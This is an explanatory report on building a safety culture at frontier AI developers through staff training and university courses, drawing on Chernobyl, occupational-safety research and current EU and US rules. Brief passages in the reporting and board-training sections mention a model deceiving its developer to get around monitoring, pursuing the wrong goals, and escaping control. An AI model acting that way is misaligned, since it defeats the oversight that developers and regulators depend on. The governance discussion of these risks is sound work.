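# Building a safety culture among AI developers: staff training and university courses

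## What a safety culture is and how teaching is meant to build one

Safety culture is the set of shared values and habits that decide how much weight an organisation's members give to safety when it competes with other goals, such as speed or cost. The term comes from nuclear power, and aviation, medicine, the railways and the oil industry have since adopted it. In artificial intelligence, it comes up mostly in discussions of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The practical question there is whether staff notice hazards, report them and act on them. Companies try to build a safety culture partly by training their employees, and universities contribute by teaching students who will later work at these companies. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from the older industries.

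### From Chernobyl to a definition

On 26 April 1986, reactor 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station exploded during an electrical test. That August, Soviet scientists presented their account of the accident at a review meeting in Vienna held by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for civil nuclear power. Within a week of the meeting, the agency's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) had written the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), which introduced the term "safety culture". INSAG identified the "human element" as the root cause. Operators had run the reactor at a power too low for stability, withdrawn nearly all of the control rods that slow the chain reaction, and switched off safety systems. INSAG's first remedy was training, with simulators that gave a realistic picture of severe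 accidents, followed by audits and a permanent awareness among staff of what any departure from procedure might lead to. INSAG linked the new term to teaching from the start, asking the IAEA to support operator education and training "so as to create a 'safety culture'".

Much of the case against the operators was later rejected. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually known as INSAG-7, reviewed newer findings from two Soviet commissions and found that some of the supposed violations had not been violations. No rule forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, and the chief engineer had authorised the staff to disconnect the emergency cooling.

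The larger change concerned the reactor itself. Each control rod carried a length of graphite below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully raised, 1.25 metres of water, which also absorbs neutrons, lay beneath the graphite. In an emergency shutdown, the descending graphite pushed that water out before the absorber arrived, which could briefly speed up the chain reaction at the bottom of the core. Full insertion took 18 seconds. INSAG now thought that the attempt to shut the reactor down had probably made an unstable situation destructive, though it doubted that anyone would ever know for certain. The operators also lacked a usable warning, because the instrument that calculated how much control-rod absorption remained in the core was about 50 metres from their console and took 10 to 15 minutes per cycle.

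Between its 1986 and 1992 reports, INSAG shifted the balance of blame from the operators towards the designers. Soviet officials had already conceded serious design flaws on the first day of the 1986 Vienna meeting, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Reactor Badly Flawed, Experts Say* (1986), and INSAG's first report had also mentioned the reactor's features. The 1992 report, INSAG-7, still criticised the staff. When they could not bring the power back up to the planned level, they rewrote the test on the spot and carried on, which INSAG called "most ill judged". But INSAG now found a deficient safety culture in Soviet reactor design, manufacture and regulation as much as in the control room. A later IAEA summary of the causes listed the design faults first and connected the lack of safety culture to the responsible organisations' inability to remedy them.

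This matters for planning training programmes because even a good course for operators could not have fixed the rods. The people whose habits most needed to change included designers who knew about the fault and left it in place.

Between those two reports, INSAG defined safety culture in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that nuclear safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance", as an overriding priority. It expected managers to provide policies, resources, clear responsibilities and rewards, and individuals to respond with a questioning attitude, care and communication. Before starting a task, for instance, a worker should ask what could go wrong and what to do if a fault occurs. Managers were also responsible for training, which INSAG wanted to go beyond skills and procedures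 so that people understood what their mistakes could cause. INSAG expected every organisation to say it already did all this, so it added a long list of questions for self-examination.

There are other definitions of safety culture. RSSB's *What is safety culture?*, a page from Britain's rail safety body, lists several, including "the way we do things around here", and accepts none as universal. The IAEA's 2016 definition, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), is no longer restricted to nuclear plants and covers protection and safety in general. INSAG described a *good* safety culture, which an organisation may lack, whereas in the everyday sense every organisation has a safety culture, strong or weak. The everyday sense is more useful to someone who wants to change that culture.

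Safety climate, the measurable part of safety culture, is what staff say in surveys about how much safety is really valued at their workplace. According to *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*, by Judge, Mosher and Simpson, the psychologist Dov Zohar first formally defined it in 1980, in a study of 20 Israeli factories. Neal and Griffin, in *Safety Climate and Safety Behaviour*, add that one person's perception is only "psychological climate", and that a group has a climate when its members share the perception. Safety climate and safety culture can differ. For example, staff at a plant with a hidden design fault may sincerely report that their managers put safety first.

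### Terms from the study of accidents

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which had reactors of the Chernobyl type, discovered that inserting the control rods could speed up the reaction. The chief design engineer told the other plants and promised changes but made none. According to the IAEA's 1992 report, people in the industry widely believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. In 1986 those conditions arose in almost every detail at Chernobyl. An organisation can learn about a possible accident from a near miss before the accident happens, but only if it analyses the near miss and acts on what it finds.

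Staff will not share such information if they expect to be punished for it. In a just culture, people can report honest mistakes without punishment, but recklessness is still sanctioned. INSAG described an early form of this in 1991, when it asked managers to learn from errors, to discipline gross negligence, and to take care that sanctions did not lead people to hide errors. In the United States, for example, a pilot who strays from an assigned altitude by mistake can report the error to a scheme that NASA runs, and the aviation regulator will normally waive the penalty, though not for deliberate violations.

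Openness includes reporting one's own errors and speaking up, which means raising a safety concern with a colleague, a superior or a reporting channel. Speaking up often takes more nerve, because the concern may be about somebody else's decision. Airlines teach it to flight crews as part of crew resource management, which trains them in communication, shared awareness and challenging a superior's decision.

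Normalisation of deviance is the gradual acceptance of departures from a safety rule because earlier departures did no visible harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, damage the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage seemed more normal. On the cold morning of *Challenger*'s last launch, a joint failed and the seven crew members died. People can know a safety rule and still come to accept departures from it, so a course that only teaches the rule may do little to prevent this.

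High-reliability organisations are those that run hazardous operations for long periods with far fewer serious accidents than expected. The standard example is the flight deck of an aircraft carrier. Organisation researchers describe a seaman on the USS *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The crew sent the ship's airborne planes to land bases until they had found the tool, and the next day his superiors commended him in a formal ceremony. The story illustrates a reporting rule that people believed in. It is weaker evidence for what causes reliability, because researchers picked such organisations for their good records and seldom compared them with similar ones with bad records.

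### The chain from teaching to fewer accidents

Any safety course assumes that teaching changes what people know, that this knowledge changes their attitudes and behaviour, and that the changed behaviour leads to fewer accidents. The usual way to check these assumptions is with a sequence that Donald Kirkpatrick, an American training specialist, set out in 1959 and that is now known as the four levels of training outcome.

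| Level | What an evaluator looks at | Example at a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | Whether trainees liked the course and found it useful | A feedback form after a workshop on reporting hazards |
| Learning | What trainees know or can do at the end | A quiz on which test results must go to the safety team |
| Behaviour | What trainees do at work | Hazard reports that trained engineers file over the next six months |
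| Results | What changes for the organisation | Fewer harmful incidents with the company's models |

Reaction is not really a link in the chain, because people can enjoy a course and learn nothing from it, or resent one that teaches them a good deal. The other three levels follow the chain closely, and the Chernobyl accident involved a failure at each step.

Teaching may not give people the knowledge they need. Chernobyl's operators knew that a minimum number of control rods had to stay in the core, but they thought the rule was meant to keep the power evenly spread. They did not know that with fewer rods, the reactor was much more prone to a runaway reaction. Their procedures were not based on a sound safety analysis, so their instructors had little to pass on. A course on AI hazards has the same problem when developers do not yet understand how a model can fail.

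People may also learn something in training without changing how they behave. Trainers call applying training at work "transfer", and it depends partly on factors outside the course, such as deadlines, bonuses and how the boss responds when somebody objects. INSAG had this in mind when it wrote that plants should not base incentives on production alone.

The last link, between behaviour and accidents, is the least obvious. Good behaviour inside a badly designed system can leave the danger unchanged. Any operator would learn to order a scram, the emergency insertion of the control rods, when a reactor behaves abnormally, but at Chernobyl the scram probably helped to destroy the reactor. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (2004) found statistical links between climate scores and observed behaviour, but concluded that the supposed path from climate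 through behaviour to accidents is "not as clear cut as commonly assumed".

Serious accidents are also rare, which makes it hard to tell whether training prevents them. Suppose a company has a one-in-twenty chance of a serious accident each year and training halves it. Ten such companies would expect two accidents in four years without the training and one with it. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. Evaluators who count accidents may therefore have to wait decades for an answer, and if they use quiz scores instead, they have to assume that better scores lead to fewer accidents.

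### Effect size and meta-analysis

One study of a training programme may score a quiz out of 20, and another may count safety checks on a factory floor. Researchers use effect size to compare such results. Effect size is the difference between the average scores of the trained and untrained groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average.

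Suppose 100 engineers take a quiz on hazards, and half of them have been trained. The trained half averages 75 points, the untrained half averages 70, and the standard deviation is 10. The effect size is (75 − 70) / 10 = 0.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained engineer does better than about 69 per cent of the untrained ones. If the course had no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. By a rule of thumb from the psychologist Jacob Cohen, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. These labels don't measure importance, since a small effect on accidents may matter far more than a large effect on a quiz.

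A meta-analysis combines the effect sizes of many studies into one weighted average that gives more weight to large and precise studies. Suppose a second study of the same course finds an effect of 0.2 among 300 engineers and a third finds 0.8 among 20. The plain average of the three results is 0.5, but the average weighted by number of participants is 0.3, because the largest study found the smallest effect.

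The pooled figure has the weaknesses of the studies it combines. Researchers publish successes more readily than failures, which pushes the average up. If a study has no untrained group and compares people only with their own earlier scores, its estimate of the course's effect includes the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime. An effect size also applies only to the outcome the researchers measured, so an effect of 0.5 on learning can't be used as an estimate of the effect on behaviour, still less on accidents.

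### How the idea reached AI

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues called for a "culture of responsibility" among AI researchers, which they hoped to promote through education, ethical statements and shared norms. They were writing about deliberate misuse by criminals and hostile states, so they wanted researchers to consider what others might do with their work, which is a different habit from noticing that one's own project is going wrong.

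Roel Dobbe's *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drew more closely on accident research, applying the lessons of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who had spent decades studying accidents in software-controlled systems. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and the institutions around it, so choices about the model alone cannot secure it. If that is right, a course that covers only technical methods for making models safer leaves out a large part of the subject.

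A year later, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, listed organisational failure as one of four sources of catastrophe, alongside malicious use, competitive racing and AI systems that escape control. They compared the risk of accidents at AI developers to the Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and *Challenger* disasters. A developer with a weak safety culture, they warned, might accidentally leak a dangerous model, have it stolen, neglect safety research or suppress its employees' concerns. Their summary proposes audits, several layers of defence and strong information security, but does not mention staff training.

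These works argued largely by analogy with other fields and did not test whether any kind of teaching changes what AI developers do. They are also dated, because they appeared before Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. A safety framework is a frontier developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a threshold is reached. A developer with such a policy has something definite to train people in, such as which tests to run, whom to tell about a worrying result, and who may stop a release.

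The people to teach fall into two groups. The first is current developers, the researchers, engineers and managers who already build AI systems. Their employer can make training compulsory, fit it to the company's own safety framework and reporting channels, and see what happens at work afterwards. It can also quickly undo the training by punishing someone who speaks up. INSAG's second report on Chernobyl is a reason to train executives too, since the decisions that mattered most there were made far from the control room.

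Future practitioners are students, and most do not yet know where they will work or on what. A university can offer them a full course in AI safety or an embedded module, which is a short ethics or safety unit inside an ordinary technical course such as machine learning. Because it cannot teach them the procedures of a company they have not joined, it has to rely on general knowledge and habits of mind that they may not use for years. Teachers can easily test what students know at exam time, but someone would have to follow them into their jobs to learn what they do five years later, when a manager wants to ship a model and a test result looks wrong.

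## What laws, codes and standards ask of staff training

Few of the rules for frontier developers mention training. European and American lawmakers have mostly required published safety frameworks, reporting channels and protection for whistleblowers, and left companies to make sure staff know about these and can use them. Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general training duty, but the EU weakened it in July 2026. Voluntary standards cover training more directly.

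### The EU Code of Practice

The AI Act puts extra obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", in practice the most capable models on the European market. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that gives these companies one way to meet those obligations. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the English text of the code's safety chapter and a statement from the chairs who led the drafting. The chairs expected the obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

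Under Measure 8.1 of the chapter's Commitment 8, signatories assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Typically a board committee oversees the process, and executives such as the head of research own the risks that their work creates. Another executive, who runs neither research nor products, monitors how the company manages those risks, and internal auditors check whether the arrangements are adequate. Measure 8.2 entitles these people to staff, money, information and computing power. Under Measure 8.3, signatories promote "a healthy risk culture" and ensure that everyone with these responsibilities takes "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". Training only engineers would therefore leave out directors and executives who share these responsibilities.

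Measure 8.3 lists seven example indicators joined by "and/or", so no single one is compulsory. It prescribes no form of proof, and the records in the last column are suggestions.

| Indicator | What it concerns | What a company could show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the safety framework clearly to staff | Knowledge | Briefing material and attendance lists |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | Channels | Minutes that record objections and the replies |
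| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and biased assessments | Incentives | Bonus rules and reporting lines for risk staff |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | Knowledge and channels | Survey questions, response rates and results |
| Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports | Channels | A log of reports and what came of each |
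| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and keeps the policy easy to find | Knowledge | Dated notices and a public web page |
| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks | Incentives | Later appraisals, pay and employment status of those who reported |

The measure does not use the word "training". The survey indicator comes closest to requiring it, because staff are unlikely to understand a long technical policy that nobody has taught them. To meet this indicator, a company must not only hold the survey but also show that staff understand the framework and are comfortable speaking up. The reporting indicator is harder to interpret, because an empty log may mean that the company has few hazards or that its staff are afraid to report them.

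The last indicator covers only people who give "competent authorities" information they have reasonable grounds to believe. An engineer who raises a concern with her manager has to rely on the vaguer indicator about challenging decisions.

How much a company must document is less clear. The drafters listed arrangements that together are enough to comply with Measure 8.1, but gave no such assurance for Measure 8.3. Signatories must be able to show the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models, the main steps in their "systemic risk assessment and mitigation". In its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), METR, a non-profit organisation that tests frontier models, interprets the same phrase elsewhere in the chapter as covering Commitments 2 to 6. On that reading, the duty to keep evidence might not extend to culture. A company would be unwise to rely on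 this, as survey results and attendance lists are easy to keep.

The Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for lab staff published by METR, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter and Meta has declined. A company that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act by other means, and the Commission warns in its guidelines that such a company may receive more requests for information.

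The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, under Article 101 of the Act, fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the July 2026 amendments also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. Providers can be fined for breaching the Act, not the Code, so a poor survey result alone would probably not lead to a fine.

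### The literacy duty in Article 4

Article 4 has a much wider reach, covering every organisation that provides AI systems in the EU or uses them professionally, whatever its size. These organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, replaced that requirement. Under the final wording in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate or use AI systems on their behalf. They have to consider what these people already know, where they will use the systems, and on whom. A new sentence adds that organisations do not have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual.

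The EU legislators said a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The law firm A&O Shearman calls the resulting duty an "obligation of means" in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company must make an effort but need not achieve a particular outcome, so doing nothing would still be a breach.

In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, gives a practical idea of what counts as an effort to build AI literacy. Organisations need no certificate, standard course or AI officer. The regulator recommends that they work out who uses which systems and with what risks, and then teach in three stages: the basics of AI, the organisation's own systems, and training for particular roles. It also advises them to record the content and length of each measure and who took part. It warns that an organisation may have breached its duty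 of care if poor AI literacy contributes to harm.

Article 4 is a poor fit for the people who build frontier models. The Act defines AI literacy mainly as the ability to deploy AI systems in an informed way and to recognise their risks. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the amended text, in which Article 2(8) also excludes from the Act most research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A frontier developer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a sensible course on using chatbots, even if the team training its next model learned nothing about how to report a hazard.

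### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries it out (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law does not require staff training, though it would be an obvious example of such a practice.

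A company can, however, create a training duty for itself. A large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the framework promises that all research staff will complete safety training every year, an otherwise voluntary course becomes a legal obligation, which also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave the promise out.

SB 53 is more specific about telling staff their rights. Developers must give clear notice to "covered employees", broadly those responsible for assessing or managing serious risks. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, mentions workplace posters, equivalent information for new and remote staff, and a yearly written notice that employees acknowledge. It says the notice is owed to all employees, but the statute,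 as Kodama and Chen quote it, is limited to covered ones. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share summaries with officers and directors every quarter.

Covered employees may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or a colleague with power to investigate. Their employer may not retaliate. Other employees in California are protected more generally when they report that their company has broken a law.

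The difference matters when the company has broken no law. Suppose a product engineer with no risk duties believes a model is dangerous, but her employer has kept every promise in its framework. She may have no protection under either provision if she reports the danger, while a colleague on the risk team who reports it is protected. Staff are unlikely to work this out from a poster, so a course for Californian employees should explain it.

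New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), legislators copied California's framework requirements, including those on internal governance. They also deleted the section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers from retaliation. Staff are still covered by New York's general whistleblower law, with no special notice of rights. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

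Neither state requires safety training as such. New York could still add a similar requirement, because a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules, including rules for further reporting.

### The NIST and ISO standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included training in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. Under Govern 2.2, an organisation's staff and partners receive training in AI risk management so that they can do their jobs in line with its policies. Govern 4.1 covers policies and practices that foster critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset" among those who design, develop, deploy and use AI. For Govern 2.2, NIST's accompanying Playbook includes a question, quoted by METR, that an auditor could ask a company: how does the organisation assess whether people have the skills, training, resources and knowledge for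 their assigned responsibilities?

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also dates from 2023. Its clause on competence covers people whose work affects how well the organisation's AI performs. The organisation must decide what they need to know, make sure they know it, and keep evidence. If it trains people to fill a gap, it must evaluate whether the training worked. The clause on awareness requires staff to know the organisation's AI policy, their own part in it and the consequences of ignoring it.

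Both documents are voluntary, though an organisation can pay an outside body to certify it against the ISO standard. They are also relevant to state law, because large developers in California, and from 2027 in New York, must describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their frameworks. A developer that cites ISO/IEC 42001 in its framework without qualification, but never checked whether its training worked, may find the omission hard to explain.

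### From rules to teaching material

Kodama and Chen show how to make such rules teachable. Their guide explains each rule in a few plain sentences, moves the legal text to footnotes and lists the reporting deadlines in short tables. A trainer could base exercises directly on it.

If an engineer discovers that an outsider has copied a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the company has five days to report this serious breach under the Code of Practice. In California, the theft of weights is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury, so the company may not have to report it to the state. If a model deceives its developer to get around the company's monitoring, California requires a report within 15 days if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless it happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.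 New York will allow 72 hours for critical safety incidents. Engineers need to know that a reporting deadline may apply and whom to call, including outside working hours, but they do not need to memorise the deadlines.

The guide also lists routes outside the company, including the AI Office's online whistleblower tool, and advises staff to consult a lawyer before making a disclosure. A company writing its own version might be tempted to leave this information out, so anyone judging a programme should check for it.

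Such material goes out of date quickly. Kodama and Chen's January 2026 guide did not treat the RAISE Act separately because they considered it similar enough to SB 53. Two months later, New York removed the act's employee protections, so an employee there who relied on the guide could now be wrong about her rights.

METR's example framework is written as a company's own policy, with instructions and legal sources in the notes. It turns the optional indicators of Measure 8.3 into a list of things the company will do, and adds California's requirements for acknowledged notices, monthly updates and quarterly summaries. It also commits the company not to use confidentiality agreements to stop employees from disclosing concerns about systemic risk. METR does not present the draft as a recommendation or claim that it fully complies with the rules.

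Copying an indicator into a binding policy is risky. For example, the model company commits to surveying staff regularly "and finding that staff are comfortable raising concerns", but a company cannot honestly promise what a survey will find. If a large Californian developer adopted that sentence, a bad result might count as a breach of its own framework, which would encourage it to ask easier questions. Promising a regular survey and a response to whatever it finds would be safer.

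The draft is also useful for teaching directors and executives. METR lists questions that the people responsible for risk should be able to answer, such as whether the company would reliably notice if a model were pursuing the wrong goals, and how hard it would be for a few employees to steal the weights or disable the monitoring. Spending an hour on either question, using the company's own evidence, would probably teach a board more than a summary of the law.

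| Rule | Status in October 2026 | Whom it binds | What it asks on training | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Measure 8.3 | Voluntary; the Commission can enforce the AI Act obligations behind it | Signatories with systemic-risk models | No set course; staff should understand the framework and know the channels | Survey results, yearly notices, a log of reports and responses |
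| AI Act, Article 4 | Binding; weaker wording since 27 July 2026 | Providers and professional users of AI systems in the EU | Measures that support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | Records of content, length and participants |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | No training as such; notice of rights to covered employees | Notices and acknowledgements, a working anonymous channel, proof that the company follows its framework |
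| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers active in New York, with extra duties for large ones | No training as such; large developers describe their internal governance | A published framework that covers internal governance |
| NIST framework, Govern 2.2 and 4.1 | Voluntary | Organisations that adopt it | Training in AI risk management; a safety-first mindset | No official test; training records and skills assessments would be reasonable |
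| ISO/IEC 42001, competence and awareness | Voluntary; certification available | Organisations that adopt it or seek certification | Competent staff who know the AI policy | Records of competence and of whether training worked |

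## Evidence from hazardous workplaces and research laboratories

The rules for AI developers barely cover how to teach safety, so a company has to look to other fields for evidence about which methods work. Most of it comes from physical work. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested safety courses on farmers, nurses, miners, builders and office staff. They found fairly good evidence that training changes what people do at work, but much weaker evidence that it reduces injuries.

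### Lectures against hands-on practice

In 2006 Michael Burke of Tulane University and five colleagues published a meta-analysis of 95 studies from 1971 to 2003, covering 20,991 people. The studies were quasi-experiments, in which researchers compared trained workers with untrained ones, or with their own earlier results, but did not assign people to training at random.

Burke's team sorted the courses by how actively trainees had to take part. They classed lectures, videos and pamphlets as least engaging. The middle group included programmed instruction, in which trainees work through material in steps, and feedback on performance. The most engaging courses used hands-on practice or behavioural modelling, in which trainees watch someone do a task properly and then do it themselves.

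Workers learned more from more engaging courses, and the most engaging courses also did more to reduce accidents, illnesses and injuries. *Development and Initial Validation of the Safety Training Engagement Scale (STE-S)*, a later paper on measuring engagement, describes the results for behaviour at work as mixed but tending to favour active methods. It also repeats the team's best-known claim, that the most engaging methods are about three times as effective as the least engaging. That ratio should not be applied to behaviour, where the differences between methods were much less consistent.

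In *The Dread Factor* (2011), Burke and another group of colleagues then examined whether the type of hazard matters. Writing about the study in his business school's magazine, Burke (2011) advised employers to concentrate highly engaging training on workers in very hazardous settings, who were the most likely to benefit from it. He added that most people who faced "hazards of an ominous nature" were not getting such training. Workers in these settings may benefit most because a realistic exercise makes a frightening danger vivid, and people pay closer attention when they fear for themselves.

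### What randomised trials found

In *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2011) accepted only randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which training, so that the groups should differ in little else. They found 22 such trials, published between 1996 and 2007, among 6,469 publications. They then discarded results from the weaker trials and rated the remaining evidence on whether training works better than no training.

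| Outcome | Trials of fair or good quality | Median effect size | Strength of evidence | Reason for the rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 2 | 2.52 | Insufficient | Large effects, but too few trials |
| Attitudes and beliefs | 1 | 0.84 | Insufficient | Too few trials |
| Behaviour | 6 | 1.09 | Strong | Enough trials, with large and consistent effects |
| Health (symptoms, illnesses, injuries) | 5 | −0.04 | Insufficient | Enough trials, but tiny and inconsistent effects |

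The evidence on both knowledge and health was called "insufficient", but for different reasons. Only two good trials measured knowledge, and both found large gains. There were enough trials on health to judge, and the typical effect was close to zero.

The figure for behaviour also needs some care, because six of the thirteen effect sizes behind it come from a single Swedish trial, in which office workers or their supervisors received feedback on physical and psychological hazards in their workplace. All six were 0.95 or higher, and without them the median would fall to 0.33. When Robson and colleagues counted each study only once, their rating of the evidence stayed the same. So training probably changes behaviour, but a company should not expect a gain of a whole standard deviation.

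The Swedish trial also shows a gap between behaviour and results. The three trained groups reported much more improvement in behaviour or working conditions than the untrained group. Six months after the training, however, all three had worse scores for aches and pains than the untrained group, though the differences were not statistically significant.

Robson's team also looked for trials that compared a more engaging course directly with a less engaging one. Three trials that were good enough to use had measured behaviour, and the median advantage of the more engaging course was only 0.06. This is weak evidence against Burke, because all three courses were single sessions and two were very brief lessons on hearing protection.

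The most encouraging comparison involved repeated teaching. In a German trial, some nursing students had seven sessions on skin care over three years, with group problem-solving and individual feedback, while others received a leaflet. The first group had healthier skin, with an effect size of 0.60, but it is unclear whether this was because the teaching was better or because there was more of it. Still, most of the courses that Robson's team reviewed consisted of one session, and 12 of the 28 sessions whose length they could determine took less than an hour. It was perhaps unrealistic to expect such courses to prevent many injuries.

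### Why the two reviews disagree

Burke's team included studies with weaker designs, such as before-and-after comparisons, which can make training look more effective than it is. For example, a factory that sends everyone on a safety course after an unusually bad year would probably have improved without the course.

The teams also compared teaching methods differently. Burke's team pooled the results for lectures and for hands-on courses separately, then compared the averages. If employers who pay for hands-on courses also buy safer machinery, this method makes the courses look more effective than they are. Robson's team avoided most of this problem by comparing methods within the same trial, but that left very few trials to analyze.

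The two teams also measured different outcomes. Burke's team looked at accidents, illnesses and injuries, while Robson's also included early symptoms such as neck pain. Ten of Robson's 22 trials concerned ergonomics, the design of work to suit the body, and four other reviews had found no good evidence that training prevents muscle and joint disorders. The negative effects on health all came from two ergonomics trials. The other three health trials, on farm accidents, box-cutter injuries and skin disease, had positive effects of 0.05 or 0.06, well below the 0.15 that Robson's team had set as the smallest worthwhile effect on health.

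The disagreement about injuries is smaller than it first appears. Robson and colleagues report that when Burke's results are restricted to studies with a comparison group, the average effect on health falls to 0.25 and appears only for highly engaging training. That is still above their own threshold of 0.15. Such hands-on training may therefore prevent some injuries, and five trials, most of which followed people for a year or less, could easily have missed the effect.

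In *Effectiveness of OHS education and training* (2010), a summary for employers from the Institute for Work & Health, Robson's team advised them to keep training their staff but not to rely on training alone. The team also said there wasn't enough evidence to recommend a particular level of engagement or number of sessions, or to recommend computers over lectures.

Later research has not settled these questions. A recent review of research on young workers, *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk*, describes a French study that followed 755 young workers. Those who had learned about safety at school had about half the injury rate of the others. The study is weak evidence for university safety courses because the pupils were not randomly assigned to safety teaching, and schools that teach safety may also send their pupils to better employers.

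Compulsory courses have a less impressive record. *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics* cites a study by Loosemore and Malouf in which construction workers' average scores for attitudes to safety rose by only 3.78 per cent after mandatory safety training. Governments that want to require training also have little research to guide them. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a review of the evidence, found 21 studies of inspections and just two of training initiatives.

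### Two accidents in university laboratories

University chemistry laboratories are the closest physical parallel to AI research. Researchers there often do things nobody has done before, many are young, and they learn much of the job from slightly older colleagues.

On 29 December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a 23-year-old research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), was working with a large quantity of tert-butyllithium, a chemical that catches fire in air. It spilled and set her clothes alight. She suffered burns over 40 per cent of her body and died three weeks later.

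*A review and critique of academic lab safety research* (Ménard and Trant, 2020) describes what had gone wrong before the fire. Sangji was not wearing a lab coat, had not clamped the bottle and was using a plastic syringe instead of a glass one. Her supervisor, Patrick Harran, knew she had little experience working independently, and said he had not trained her to handle such chemicals. A more senior researcher thought he might have given her some general advice, but he did not follow the manufacturer's instructions himself and did not believe he had ever read them.

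Other failures occurred outside the laboratory. University policy did not require protective equipment. Safety officers knew that researchers used it inconsistently but could not penalize them. In the previous 14 months, two similar accidents had injured UCLA students in other groups, and the university had not reported either to the state regulator. A safety course might have taught Sangji to clamp the bottle, but it would not have given safety officers the power to impose penalties.

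About a year later, on 7 January 2010, a graduate student at Texas Tech University lost three fingers and injured an eye when an explosive compound he was grinding, nickel hydrazine perchlorate, detonated. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that usually investigates industrial accidents, examined the case and described "systemic deficiencies" in the university's safety management when it announced its final report (CSB, 2011). Its investigators criticised the professors in charge of the research, among others, and found a lack of accountability and oversight, according to the trade magazine report *CSB* (ISHN, 2011).

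The board asked the American Chemical Society, the chemists' professional body, to write guidance on evaluating hazards in laboratories. It also asked the federal workplace regulator to issue a bulletin on the physical hazards of chemicals, such as explosions. *Changing a Culture* (Casadonte, 2016), a presentation from Texas Tech's chemistry department, recounts that the university had to add physical risks to its existing "chemical hygiene plan". Before that change, even a student who knew the plan well could have been poorly prepared for an explosion.

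Casadonte's timeline also shows that the laboratory reopened on 11 February 2010, five weeks after the accident. The university released the results of its own investigation in April. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary TTU R3* (2015), the university had by 2015 revised the plan and introduced a training programme to go with it, and the board closed that recommendation as acceptably carried out. The board based its decision on the plan and the programme, which are evidence of effort but do not show whether students now handle explosives differently.

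### What laboratory training has and has not changed

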